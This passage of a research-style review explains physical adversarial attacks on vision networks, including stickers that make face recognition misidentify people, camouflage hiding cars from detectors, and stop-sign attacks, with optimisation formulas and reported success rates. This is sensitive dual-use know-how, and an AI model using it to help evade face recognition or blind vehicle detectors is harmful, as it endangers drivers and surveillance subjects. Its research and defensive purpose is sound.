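# Physical adversarial attacks and defences in computer vision: tasks, forms, methods and evidence

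## How a physical attack differs from a digital one

An adversarial attack on a computer-vision system is a deliberate change to its input, chosen to make the system answer wrongly. Most vision systems now use neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers (weights) tuned on labelled images. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too faint for people to notice could change the answers of the best networks of the day. The first such attacks were digital, meaning that they altered the pixels in the image file after the camera had captured them. A physical attack alters an object, the light or the sensor before the camera captures the image, for instance with a sticker on a stop sign or a film over a lens. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported the first systematic test of whether adversarial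 changes still work when seen through a camera. They often did, though the subtlest changes became much less effective.

Most of the experiments target either an image classifier or an object detector. A classifier assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list for the whole picture and outputs the most probable one. A detector outputs a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and discards those that score below a threshold. Detectors are harder to attack because they predict where things are as well as what they are, and use the surrounding scene for context, as Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one region and optimised to change a network's output. The first such patch could make a classifier output any label its designers chose, but *DPatch* (2018)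 reports that it failed against the detector Faster R-CNN, and that a patch worked only once it was designed to attack the boxes and the labels together.

An attacker may want a classifier to give any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). A detector can also be made to miss a real object (a hiding attack) or report an object that is not there (an appearing attack). The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) credits Song and colleagues with the first physical demonstration of both, on stop signs, under the names disappearance attack and creation attack.

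### The digital attack in symbols

Let x be an image, stored as pixel values from 0 to 255, let f be the network and y the correct answer. If f(x) = y, then x + d is an adversarial example when

$$f(x+d)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|d\|\leq\varepsilon .$$

The double bars denote the size of the change, and ε is its upper limit. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) lists the usual measures: L0 is the number of altered pixels, L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Under an L∞ limit of 8, the attacker may alter every pixel, but no value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The limit is a proxy for invisibility. Without it, replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a cat would count as an attack.

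An attacker who knows the weights finds d with calculus. The gradient of the network's error J gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the error. The "fast" method that Kurakin and colleagues used takes a single step of full size in that direction:

$$x_{adv}=x+\varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)).$$

The iterative methods take many small steps instead of one large one, and clip the result back inside the limit after each step. This produces a finer pattern, which fools the network more often as long as nothing disturbs the pixels.

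### From the object to the network

A physical attacker cannot feed x + d directly to the network. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole system as f(T(x + d)), where T (a different letter in the paper) covers everything that the printer, the camera and the cropping software do to the picture. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) splits the process into two steps and writes the attacked image as x + R(M(d), c), where M is manufacture and R is the re-sampling of the made object by a camera in surroundings c. Both steps lose information, first in manufacture and then in re-sampling.

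Manufacturing can alter a physical attack because printers do not reproduce colours exactly. Xu and colleagues, who used an ordinary office laser printer, found printing to be the main obstacle in their experiment. Wang and colleagues expect the paper to matter too, with smooth art paper preserving more of a pattern than whiteboard paper. Some attackers design their patterns using only printable colours.

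**Placement.** *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested a printed patch meant to suppress every correct detection in a fixed indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a tennis racket and a few other objects. The patch worked only near its target. When it was pasted into the image digitally, it no longer affected the racket at a gap of about 400 pixels. The patch tolerated rotations of up to 40° about two axes but failed beyond 20° about the third.

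**Light.** In the same room, the printed patch stopped working once the scene became so bright that pixels saturated at their maximum value. Brightening the image file by computer did no such harm to the digital patch. Under a coloured lamp the gap was wider still: the detector scored 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the closest digital imitation, on an accuracy scale (mAP, explained below) where a low score means a successful patch. Outdoors the air itself interferes. Cheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, model the colour of an object at distance r as

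$$I_r = I_0\,e^{-\beta r} + S\,(1-e^{-\beta r}),$$

where I₀ is the colour close up, S the colour of the sky behind it and β a measure of haze. Every colour drifts towards S, so the contrast between two parts of a pattern shrinks by the factor e^(−βr).

**Distance and angle.** The width of an object in the image, in pixels, is the focal length (also in pixels) times the real width, divided by the distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 10 cm square sticker is 1,000 × 0.1 / 10 = 10 pixels wide at 10 m and about 3 at 30 m, so its area falls from 100 pixels to 11. Viewing it from 60° to one side halves its width again. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) argued that the attacker does not control where the camera stands, and found that changing the distance severely disrupted most of the attacks it tested. Later attackers responded by optimising a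 pattern over many simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Moving closer enlarges the pattern but doesn't always help the attacker. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) reports that a nearby stop sign is hard to hide, presumably because the detector then has so much more detail to use.

**Lens and sensor.** Cameras commonly have an anti-aliasing filter, which blurs the light to remove detail finer than the sensor can record properly. Each element of the sensor then averages the light that falls on it. Cheng and colleagues explain that only the coarse parts of a pattern remain at long range. They also found that the coarse pattern that works far away can conflict with the pattern that works close up.

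A camera's image signal processor turns the sensor's raw readings into a finished picture. It fills in missing colour values, removes noise, corrects the white balance and adjusts tone and sharpness. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) notes that hardware versions are proprietary and that users don't know how they behave. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) showed that this processing can destroy an adversarial pattern, amplify it or introduce one. Their patterns fooled a classifier 92% of the time behind one processor and were designed not to fool it behind others. For most attackers, this effect is accidental. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues photographed the same scenes with six cameras. A well-known earlier patch hid the person in 0% to 35% of cases, depending on the camera,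 while a patch they had optimised against a simulated image processor did so in 90% to 100%.

Detectors often shrink images before processing them. The detector in the six-camera test took images of 640 by 640 pixels. If a camera's frames are 1,920 pixels wide, shrinking them to 640 leaves the 10 cm sticker about 3 pixels across at 10 m and a single pixel across at 30 m.

### Why faint changes rarely survive

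All of these problems affect a faint change spread over the whole image. A shift of 4 or 8 steps out of 255 can easily disappear in a printer's colour error or a sensor's noise. The pattern also depends on the values of neighbouring pixels changing in different directions, and blur averages out those differences. When the target is a solid object, the attacker also can't alter the whole image, because they can paint a sign but not the street behind it.

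Kurakin and colleagues measured the loss. They printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, cropped the pictures automatically and ran the classifier again. Their destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly again after this treatment. For 102 randomly chosen images per condition, judged by the network's top answer, the rates were:

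| Method | ε = 16 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (one step) | 12.5% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative | 40.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% | 71.7% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely label | 72.2% | 86.3% | 90.3% | 82.1% |

Methods that made subtler changes to the image lost more of their adversarial examples when the images were printed and photographed. Tests with simulated distortions also point to the subtlety of the changes as the cause. Changing brightness or contrast stopped fewer than 5% of the images from the first two methods from fooling the classifier, while blur, noise and JPEG compression stopped up to 80–90% of those from the iterative methods. Seven in eight of the examples with the coarsest changes still fooled the classifier after being photographed, though the test conditions were easy, with flat paper photographed almost straight on in normal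 indoor light.

Xu and colleagues made very faint changes that still fooled the network after being printed and photographed. They included the printer and phone in the optimisation by repeatedly printing the image, photographing it, computing the network's error from the photograph and adjusting the file. After twelve rounds, with no pixel value changed by more than 4 steps, the network misclassified all six test images. When they computed the same attack only on the file, the network still classified three of the six correctly once they were printed. This refutes the idea that camera distortion is a defence in itself. But the test covered only six images, one printer and one phone. The method also needs repeated photographs through the imaging chain it is meant to work on, and someone who puts a sticker on a road sign does not have access to the cameras of passing cars.

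### Access, budget, visibility and time

A digital attack is easier to optimise than a physical one, but the access it requires is harder to get. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) observes that digital attacks implicitly assume control of the camera or of the memory that holds its images. A physical attacker only needs to put something in front of the lens.

A digital attacker may change every pixel slightly, whereas a physical attacker is usually limited to a small area but may change it in any way. Kurakin and colleagues draw this contrast between their own work and the adversarial glasses of Sharif and colleagues, which could alter only the pixels on the frames, but by a large amount. In the stop-sign experiments of *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, the detector still found the two lightly altered signs after printing, and only the heavily altered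 one was hard to detect.

Physical patterns tend to be visible, so stealth has to be defined differently. Wang and colleagues ask that a physical example be perceptible but not conspicuous, so that a passer-by takes it for graffiti, wear or fashion. This standard is looser than a limit on pixel values and much harder to measure.

The last difference is that a physical attack has to keep working over time, while a digital attack on a photograph has to work only once, on an image the attacker holds. A car travelling at 15 metres per second with a camera that takes 30 frames per second records 40 frames between 30 m and 10 m from a sign, and the sticker appears at a different size in each. A hiding attack that works in 80% of them leaves 8 frames in which the detector detects the sign. Whether 8 are enough for the car to brake depends on the software that uses the detector's output, which most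 studies of patches leave out.

### Attacks on objects and attacks on image capture

The discussion so far has assumed that the attacker puts a pattern on the object. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these attacks from ones that interfere with the camera's imaging, for example with a transparent film or an optical element in front of the lens. In *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023), the attacker searches for a small patch's position, width, transparency and colour, then sticks it on the lens without altering the target.

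Unlike a sticker on an object, a patch on the lens stays in the same place in the image whatever the object's distance, so the sticker calculation above does not apply. But the attacker has to reach the camera, and a patch strong enough to mislead the network may also spoil the image enough for the owner to notice. Projected light falls between the two because it changes how the object looks without the attacker touching the object or the camera.

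### Success rate and mAP

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker achieves their goal. For hiding attacks, Wei, Wang and colleagues define it as 1 − TP′/TP, where TP is the number of correct detections without the patch and TP′ the number with it. If a detector correctly finds 50 people without the patch and only 10 with it, the rate is 80%.

Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a detector performs, so a lower value means a stronger attack. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. The average precision for one class of object is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean over all classes.

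Average precision and attack success rate can rank attacks differently. In digital tests by Wei and colleagues, a rival patch lowered the detector's average precision for people to 21.2%, while their own patch lowered it to 37.7%. Yet their own patch had the higher success rate, at 54.4% against 44.5%. They attribute the conflict to patches that make the detector draw spurious boxes, which sharply lowers its precision even where it still finds the person. In the same test, a patch of random noise had a success rate of 7.3%, which is a reason to distrust any success rate reported without such a control.

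Success rates from different studies are seldom comparable because the trials differ. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) bases its results on 20 runs at each combination of distance and angle, while the six-camera study uses 120 photographs per patch, 20 from each camera. The 2026 patch was strongest at 1 to 1.5 m, which is little guide to how it would perform against a street camera. The choice of images also affects the results. When Kurakin and colleagues photographed randomly chosen images altered by the fast method at ε = 16, the classifier got 36.4% of them right. With the same printer and phone, it got only 5.1% right when they first selected images on which the attack had succeeded with high confidence in digital form. Even two figures from one abstract may not be comparable. *DAP* (Guesmi et al., 2024) reports 82.28% in digital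 tests and 65% in physical ones, but the first figure is for the detector YOLOv7 and the second is for the much smaller YOLOv3-tiny, so the difference does not measure how much less effective the attack was in the physical world.

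## How attacks and defences are classified

In a survey of work from 2015 to 2025, Wei, Pu and colleagues classify physical attacks by task (what the attacked network does), form (what the attacker puts in front of the camera) and method (how much the attacker knows). An attack's success rate means little without these three details. The survey classifies defences separately, by where each one acts between the image and the final answer.

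### Tasks, forms and methods

The task is what the attacked network does. Wei, Pu and colleagues list face recognition, self-driving, security surveillance, remote sensing (reading images from drones and satellites) and embodied agents, which move through a real or simulated space and act on what they see. Self-driving includes reading signs and traffic lights, detecting vehicles, finding lane lines, estimating depth from a single camera and interpreting data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. In face recognition, researchers call an untargeted attack dodging, because the system no longer recognises the wearer. They call a targeted attack impersonation, because the system mistakes the wearer for a specific other person.

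An attack's form is the physical thing that carries it. Patches are the most common form, and the survey divides them into meaningless ones, which look like abstract noise, and meaningful ones, which look like ordinary things such as cartoon stickers. Optical attacks either shine light on the object or disturb the camera's imaging. The last form is the 3D-printed object, whose shape misleads a laser scanner or whose surface misleads a camera. A scanner records only scattered points on a surface, so it can miss the details the attack depends on.

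The attack method depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, they know the architecture, the weights and the training data, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, they see at most the network's outputs. In a grey-box attack, they know part of the system, such as the architecture but not the weights.

*Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021) shows how the axes combine. It searches for the position and angle at which an ordinary cartoon sticker on a person's face makes a face recognition system identify them as somebody else. The task is face recognition, the form is a meaningful patch, and the method is black-box, because the search uses only the system's answers to submitted images. An attack by Nguyen and colleagues that projects a pattern onto the face has the same task, but its form is optical and its method is white-box, so it requires a projector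 and the network's weights.

### Where the papers are

The survey's tables of representative attacks have 57 entries (one camouflage method appears twice). Counted by category, they divide as follows:

| Task | Entries | Patch | Light or laser | Other form | White-box | Black-box | Both, or grey-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-driving | 34 | 19 | 11 | 4 | 18 | 14 | 2 |
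| Surveillance | 15 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 57 | 39 | 14 | 4 | 34 | 20 | 3 |

The survey has no table for remote sensing or embodied agents. It discusses three papers on attacks against aerial images, but reports a physical test on such images for only one of them, and it discusses one attack on an embodied agent. Evidence on 3D-printed objects is also limited, with two entries, both aimed at LiDAR.

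The imbalance is greater for defences. All 31 in the survey's table defend against patches, although 18 of the 57 attack entries use some other form. Eleven of the defences act before the network, 19 inside it and one after it. Only nine have been tested on physical patches as well as digital ones. Twelve come with a mathematical guarantee, and all of those have been tested only digitally.

These counts cover published attacks that Wei, Pu and colleagues judged representative, so they do not measure how often anyone attempts such attacks. Three of the surveillance attacks could also be classed as either white-box or black-box. The table marks an adversarial T-shirt, a natural-looking clothing patch and a board of infrared bulbs as white-box, but the survey's text describes all three as transfer attacks, which are white-box towards the substitute model and black-box towards the real target.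 Counting them as black-box would raise the black-box share in surveillance from 2 in 15 to 5 in 15.

### Other ways of sorting

Wei, Tang and colleagues organise their survey by task and by adversarial medium, their term for the object that carries the pattern. Their ten media are stickers, patches, clothing, images, light, cameras, eyeglasses, 3D-printed objects, bulbs and makeup, compared with the three forms used by Wei, Pu and colleagues. Stickers and patches account for 22 of the 46 attacks they survey. They also judge each attack on effectiveness, stealthiness and robustness, which they call a trilemma because existing attacks usually give up some of one to gain another. For example, a large bright pattern may fool the network from many angles, but passers-by will notice it.

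The two surveys classify some attacks differently. Wei, Pu and colleagues classify a triangular shadow cast on a road sign as a meaningful patch, while Wei, Tang and colleagues put it under light. A translucent sticker on the lens counts as disturbed camera imaging in the first scheme and as a sticker in the second. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* gives camouflage that covers a whole car its own category, on the grounds that a flat patch works only from certain views, whereas a texture can wrap around the object. Wei, Pu and colleagues count such camouflage as a patch, which is one reason patches dominate their tables.

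The survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues classifies attacks by which step of the process the attacker's technique addresses, either the manufacture of the pattern or its re-sampling by a sensor. The scheme also covers attacks on speech recognition, where a loudspeaker replaces the printer and a recorder replaces the camera.

The process scheme is the most useful of these for explaining why an attack failed, because it shows at which step the pattern lost its effect. It's less useful to someone protecting a particular system who wants to know what to look for. The surveys also define "robustness" differently. Wei, Tang and colleagues use it to cover success against other networks as well as in different light or at different distances. Wang, Wang and colleagues use it only for resistance to the surroundings and call success against other networks "transferability". The distinction matters because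 a pattern can work in rain and glare but fail on a detector that its maker never tried.

### Attacks by query

A query attack needs no knowledge of the network. The attacker submits a trial image, reads the answer and uses it to choose the next trial. If the target returns a probability with its answer, the attack is score-based, and the attacker can tell whether a failed trial came closer to success. If the target returns only its final decision, the attack is decision-based, and progress is much harder to measure.

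Wei, Guo and Yu ran a score-based search. They described each trial by a short list of numbers θ, which included the sticker's position and its rotation. Let g(x; s, θ) be the photograph x with the sticker s applied in that way, and f(image, t) the probability that the system gives to identity t. For dodging, the attacker wants the true identity t̂ to score as low as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; f(g(x;s,\theta),\hat t).$$

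For impersonation of a chosen person t*, the quantity to minimise is 1 − f(g(x; s, θ), t*).

The attacker cannot follow a gradient here, partly because the model's weights are unavailable and partly because the range of allowed sticker positions has gaps. The gaps exist because the researchers kept the sticker off the eyes, the mouth and other features, since many face recognition systems check for blinking or mouth movement to confirm that a face is live.

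They instead used differential evolution, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with a population of random placements and queries the target once for each. It then combines existing placements into new candidates, queries those, and keeps a candidate only if it scores better than the placement it would replace. This repeats until a placement succeeds or the attacker reaches a limit on rounds.

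The researchers shortened the search by studying where successful placements lie. They tried one sticker at every permitted position on 1,000 photographs from each of two face collections. Among the faces on which any position worked, the successful positions formed clusters, usually just one, in 96.5% of cases in one collection and 97.8% in the other. Their algorithm therefore generates some candidates close to the best placements found so far and the rest by random combination, so that it can search a promising region without being confined to it.

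The search runs on edited photographs, in which a computer bends the sticker to follow the curve of the face. A person wears a real sticker only after the search is finished. In the best case, the sticker fooled the system in 98.46% of video frames while the wearer kept changing head pose. This kind of attack avoids most of the printing problems that weaken computed patterns, because a shop-bought sticker has no exact colours to reproduce. The clusters also leave some room for careless placement.

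This search requires many queries. For example, a population of 50 placements evolved over 40 rounds would need about 2,000, which a service that limits or monitors requests could notice.

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, made the attack more efficient by optimising the pattern as well as its position. They showed on 1,000 face images that the two depend on each other. A pattern computed for a spot beside the eye resembled an eye of a different shape, and one computed for the eyebrow resembled an eyebrow. When they moved a finished pattern around the face, it worked only near its original position. Optimising one while the other is fixed can therefore miss the best combination.

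A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 values, far too many to tune by trial and error on somebody else's system. To search for the patch's pattern and position together, the researchers computed the pattern from a weighted combination of gradients from several surrogates, which are substitute networks that the attacker fully controls. The attacker then tunes only the weights, the size of the gradient step and the patch's two coordinates.

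The attacker tunes these variables with reinforcement learning. A small network, the agent, takes the face image and proposes values for them. The attacker computes the resulting patch, submits the patched image to the target and uses the target's score to compute a reward that adjusts the agent's next proposal. If one surrogate resembles the target, its weight should rise. The agent learns from scratch on each image, so it needs no training beforehand.

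In the best case, this method succeeded on 96.65% of images with an average of 11 queries. According to Wei, Pu and colleagues, it cut the number of queries from thousands to dozens. However, the attacker also needs several face recognition networks and must compute gradients on them, which the query count doesn't include. The survey classifies the attack as query-based, but most of its pattern comes from transfer, and 11 queries would probably achieve little if none of the surrogate networks resembled the target.

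Other attackers have shrunk the search by choosing attacks with few variables. The shadow on the road sign is a triangle, so six coordinates define its corners. Its designers used particle swarm optimisation, in which each of a group of trial solutions moves towards the best points found so far. Another method learns a probability distribution over good patch positions instead of a single position, which helps when attacking an unfamiliar face recognition network.

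All of these attacks assume that the attacker can see the target model's outputs. An online face recognition service returns them, often with scores. A stranger gets no such feedback from a passing car or a street camera, and Wei, Pu and colleagues observe that attackers in driving and surveillance rarely have access to a model's outputs. Attackers have to rely on transfer for those targets.

### Attacks by transfer

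In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the pattern on a surrogate model and hopes that it also fools the target. It often does, because networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar features. The attack can fail if the pattern overfits to the surrogate, exploiting a quirk that the target doesn't share.

The usual remedy is an ensemble, a group of surrogates that the pattern has to fool together. Let p be the pattern and Lᵢ(p) the loss on surrogate i, here the confidence with which it still detects the object. The simplest ensemble attack minimises a weighted sum:

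$$\min_p\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_i(p).$$

A sum can hide a failure. Suppose that pattern A leaves two detectors with confidences of 0.10 and 0.70, while pattern B leaves both at 0.45. With equal weights the attacker prefers A, whose total is 0.80 against 0.90. But if the detectors report anything above 0.50, A is still visible to one of them and B to neither. Some attackers therefore use a min-max form,

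$$\min_p\,\max_{w}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_i(p),$$

in which the weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and shift towards whichever surrogate is hardest to fool. This version picks B.

Meta-learning takes the idea further by simulating transfer to an unseen network during optimisation. The attacker usually holds out one surrogate, improves the pattern on the others, tests it on the held-out one, and uses both results for the update. The held-out surrogate changes from round to round. This favours improvements that carry over to a network the pattern wasn't built on. Adv-Makeup (2021) applied meta-learning to face recognition, using a generator network to produce a pattern in the form of makeup, which few people would find suspicious. Wei, Pu and colleagues report that it had higher success rates than earlier attacks on two commercial face recognition services.

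Adding surrogates can create a problem because their gradients may conflict. If one network's gradient would lighten a car door and another's would darken it, the two largely cancel out. The conflict is worse for a physical attacker, who can change only the object's surface. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, designed a method to address this problem and tested it on camouflage that covers a car.

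They begin with the choice of surrogates. For two detectors a and b with gradients g_a and g_b on the same image, they compute the cosine similarity

$$S(a,b)=\frac{\langle g_a,g_b\rangle}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|},$$

which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. They start from the least similar pair in a pool of detectors and keep adding the one that least resembles those already chosen. This led to four surrogates. A pair of closely related detectors gave much poorer transfer than pairs of dissimilar ones, and a fifth surrogate added almost nothing to the four.

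The pattern has to lower the surrogates' confidence in the car and flatten the signals in their intermediate layers, because different networks are more likely to share these signals than their final outputs. The method combines the gradients separately for each block of 16 by 16 pixels in the car's texture, since two networks' gradients may conflict on the door but align on the roof. Within each block, it makes the gradients perpendicular and equal in length so that they don't cancel, then adds them, giving more weight to the surrogates that still detect the car.

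In a driving simulator, the camouflage pushed the detector's confidence below 50% in 76.8% of cases on the surrogates, the detectors used to optimise it. On detectors not used in the optimisation, the rate was 82.1% for convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods, and 80.0% for transformers, which compare regions across the whole image. The rate may be lower on the surrogates because each rate is an average over different networks, and choosing the most dissimilar surrogates may well select ones that are harder to fool. When the researchers wrapped the camouflage around a 1:18 model car and photographed it, all three rates fell by 9 to 11 percentage points.

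Liu and colleagues argue that flattening intermediate signals makes the attack transfer, because without it the success rate fell by 13 points on unfamiliar convolutional networks and 15 on unfamiliar transformers. But the rate also fell by 19 points on the surrogates themselves, so flattening seems to strengthen the attack on all of these models. These figures don't show that it helps transfer in particular.

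The researchers also measured transfer between tasks. The networks in the lower half of the table perform semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. Their score is the overlap between the region they label as car and the true car region. The detectors' score is average precision. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Network | Plain car | Built on Swin-T and YOLOv3 (two detectors) | Built on Swin-T and KNet (one detector, one segmenter) |
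|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T, detection | 93.8 | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| DINO, detection | 80.7 | 16.6 | 24.2 |
| Cascade R-CNN, detection | 89.8 | 21.8 | 28.8 |
| KNet, segmentation | 83.8 | 71.4 | 37.9 |
| SAN, segmentation | 84.4 | 80.4 | 63.2 |
| MaskFormer, segmentation | 85.1 | 54.7 | 27.1 |

Camouflage optimised on two detectors transferred well to two others, whose scores fell by 64 and 68 points, compared with 52 for the surrogate Swin-T. It transferred poorly to segmentation, where SAN lost only 4 points. Including a segmentation network in the optimisation weakened the attack somewhat against detectors but greatly strengthened it against segmenters. The effect still varied between segmenters, with losses of 46 points for KNet, which was a surrogate, 21 for SAN and 58 for MaskFormer.

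How much effectiveness an attack loses when it is used on a different network therefore varies, and the network's family doesn't reliably predict the loss. Liu and colleagues found that camouflage built using only the transformer Swin-T fooled convolutional networks more often than camouflage built using YOLOv3, which is also convolutional. They attribute this to Swin-T's gradients being more similar to those of the tested networks. An attacker would have to examine the target network to compute this similarity.

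Some attackers try to get around this by sending the target model many images, training a surrogate on its outputs and then attacking the surrogate. Wei, Pu and colleagues call these attacks hybrid and note that researchers have demonstrated the two steps separately but have rarely used a stolen model to create a physical attack.

### Partial knowledge and poisoned data

The surveys disagree most about grey-box attacks. Wei, Tang and colleagues define a grey-box attacker as one who knows the network's structure and may query it, but doesn't have the weights. Wei, Pu and colleagues' definition also covers knowledge of the sensor, such as how a camera reads out its rows of pixels, and access to the training process.

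An attacker with access to training can poison the data so that the network learns something false. In one example from the survey, a traffic-light recogniser is being trained further for a new city. The attacker places a screen near the lights that shows a particular pattern for each colour, and the network learns to associate the pattern with the colour. The attack's designers tested it only in a virtual environment. Wei, Tang and colleagues exclude poisoning from adversarial attacks because it corrupts a network during training, whereas an adversarial attack fools one that is already trained. Their boundary is the clearer of the two, since a defence that inspects camera images for odd patches does not help a network already trained on poisoned data.

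### The three stages of defence

A pre-processing defence changes or screens the image before the network receives it, typically by finding a suspicious region and covering, smoothing or repainting it. An in-processing defence changes the network's training or architecture. A post-processing defence checks the network's output against other evidence, for example by testing whether an object labelled as a stop sign is octagonal.

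An owner can add a pre-processing step to a network they cannot retrain, but every image then takes longer to process. An in-processing defence may need no extra step in use, but the owner must be able to alter the network. The boundaries between stages are sometimes unclear. Wei, Pu and colleagues list one defence as pre-processing although it blurs signals inside the network's first layer, and they classify one family of smoothing defences as pre-processing in their text but as in-processing in their table.

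How much a test of a defence proves depends on what the attacker knew about it. An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence it must defeat. Suppose that a defence D cleans the image before the network f classifies it. An attacker who ignores the defence looks for a pattern p that makes the error J(f(xₚ), y) large, where xₚ is the image containing the pattern and y the correct answer. The adaptive attacker solves

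$$\max_p\; J(f(D(x_p)),y)$$

instead, and so finds patterns that still work after cleaning. If the defence involves a step without a usable gradient, such as cutting out a region, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation. Against an output check, they can add a penalty for raising the alarm and search for patterns that fool the network quietly.

A defence that stops existing patches may therefore fail once attackers learn how it works. Wei, Tang and colleagues write that most earlier heuristic defences could not withstand a white-box attacker who adapts to them. Certified defences are meant to prevent this by proving that no attack in a stated class, such as any patch up to a given size, can change the model's output. The proof also covers adaptive attacks within that class.

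## Print-and-photograph experiments on objects and road signs

In a print-and-photograph experiment, researchers use a network they can inspect to compute a pattern, print it, photograph the print from chosen positions and run the network on the photographs. The method is cheap and lets them change one condition at a time, such as the camera's distance. Much of the early evidence on physical attacks comes from such experiments, which also led to the first dispute about whether these attacks threaten cars.

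### The dispute of 2017

In their 2016 test of printed images, Kurakin and colleagues photographed altered prints, with unaltered prints as a control. With the one-step method at ε = 16, the classifier correctly labelled 36.4% of the photographs of altered prints, compared with 79.8% for unaltered prints. The iterative method aimed at the least likely label was by far the strongest on the image files, where accuracy fell to 1.0%, but accuracy on the photographs was 60.0%, not far below the 71.1% for unaltered prints. At ε = 4, accuracy on photographs of altered and unaltered prints differed by one percentage point, so printing and photographing had removed almost all of the attack's effect.

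The same team tested some of the prints on an open-source phone app that ran a different network, and the app's labels changed too. This was a demonstration, and the team reported no success rate.

All of these photographs were nearly straight on. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* reports what happened when the camera moved. The researchers photographed stop signs from a car and altered 100 of the images to hide the sign from YOLO, a widely used detector. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, which for such small signs corresponds to a few metres of road. To favour the attacker, they allowed a very large change, with ε = 51. YOLO detected the following shares of the printed signs:

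| Printed sign | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS (a search for a small change that works) | 34% | 33% |

The iterative pattern more than halved the detection rate at 0.5 m but had almost no effect at 1.5 m. In a second test, the researchers fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. In one run, the detector misclassified an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and classified it correctly in the others. The researchers argued that a car could classify a sign by majority vote over successive frames, and that adversarial signs might remain a curiosity unless someone found a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

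The results are less reassuring than the title. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 m, so the attack had few correct detections to disrupt at that distance. The attack also tried to suppress every output of the detector, including those unrelated to the sign, and the researchers acknowledged that this wasted effort. When they computed three patterns against a separate sign classifier, the one-step pattern became more effective with distance, probably because it was coarser. It lowered the recognition rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 m and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 m. Each pattern therefore had a range at which it worked best, and none of the three methods optimised for several ranges at once.

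### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, published a method for optimising over many views in the same month. An ordinary targeted attack looks for a pattern p that makes the target label y* as probable as possible in one image. But the network receives some view t(p), where t stands for the rotation, distance, lighting and printing error of that occasion. The attacker can't know t in advance. They can describe a distribution T of likely views and maximise the average result over it:

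$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(p))\big].$$

A limit on the average difference between the altered and the original object, as seen after the transformation, keeps the object recognisable to people.

No computer can evaluate every possible view. However, the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a random sample of n views gives a usable estimate:

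$$\nabla_p\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(p))\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_p\log P(y^*\mid t_i(p)).$$

At each step, the attacker samples new views, computes the gradient for each, and updates the pattern using the average gradient. This requires a differentiable simulation of printing and viewing.

Suppose there are only four views. A pattern that gives the target label a probability of 0.99 in one view and 0.05 in each of the other three averages 0.285, which is lower than the average for a pattern that scores 0.7 in all four. But a plain average, like a sum over surrogate networks, can hide a failure. A pattern that scores 0.95 in three views and 0.05 in the fourth averages 0.725, which is higher than the steady pattern's 0.7. The logarithm in the formula corrects for this by penalising very low probabilities heavily, so the pattern that fails in one view rates only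 as well as one that scores about 0.46 in all four.

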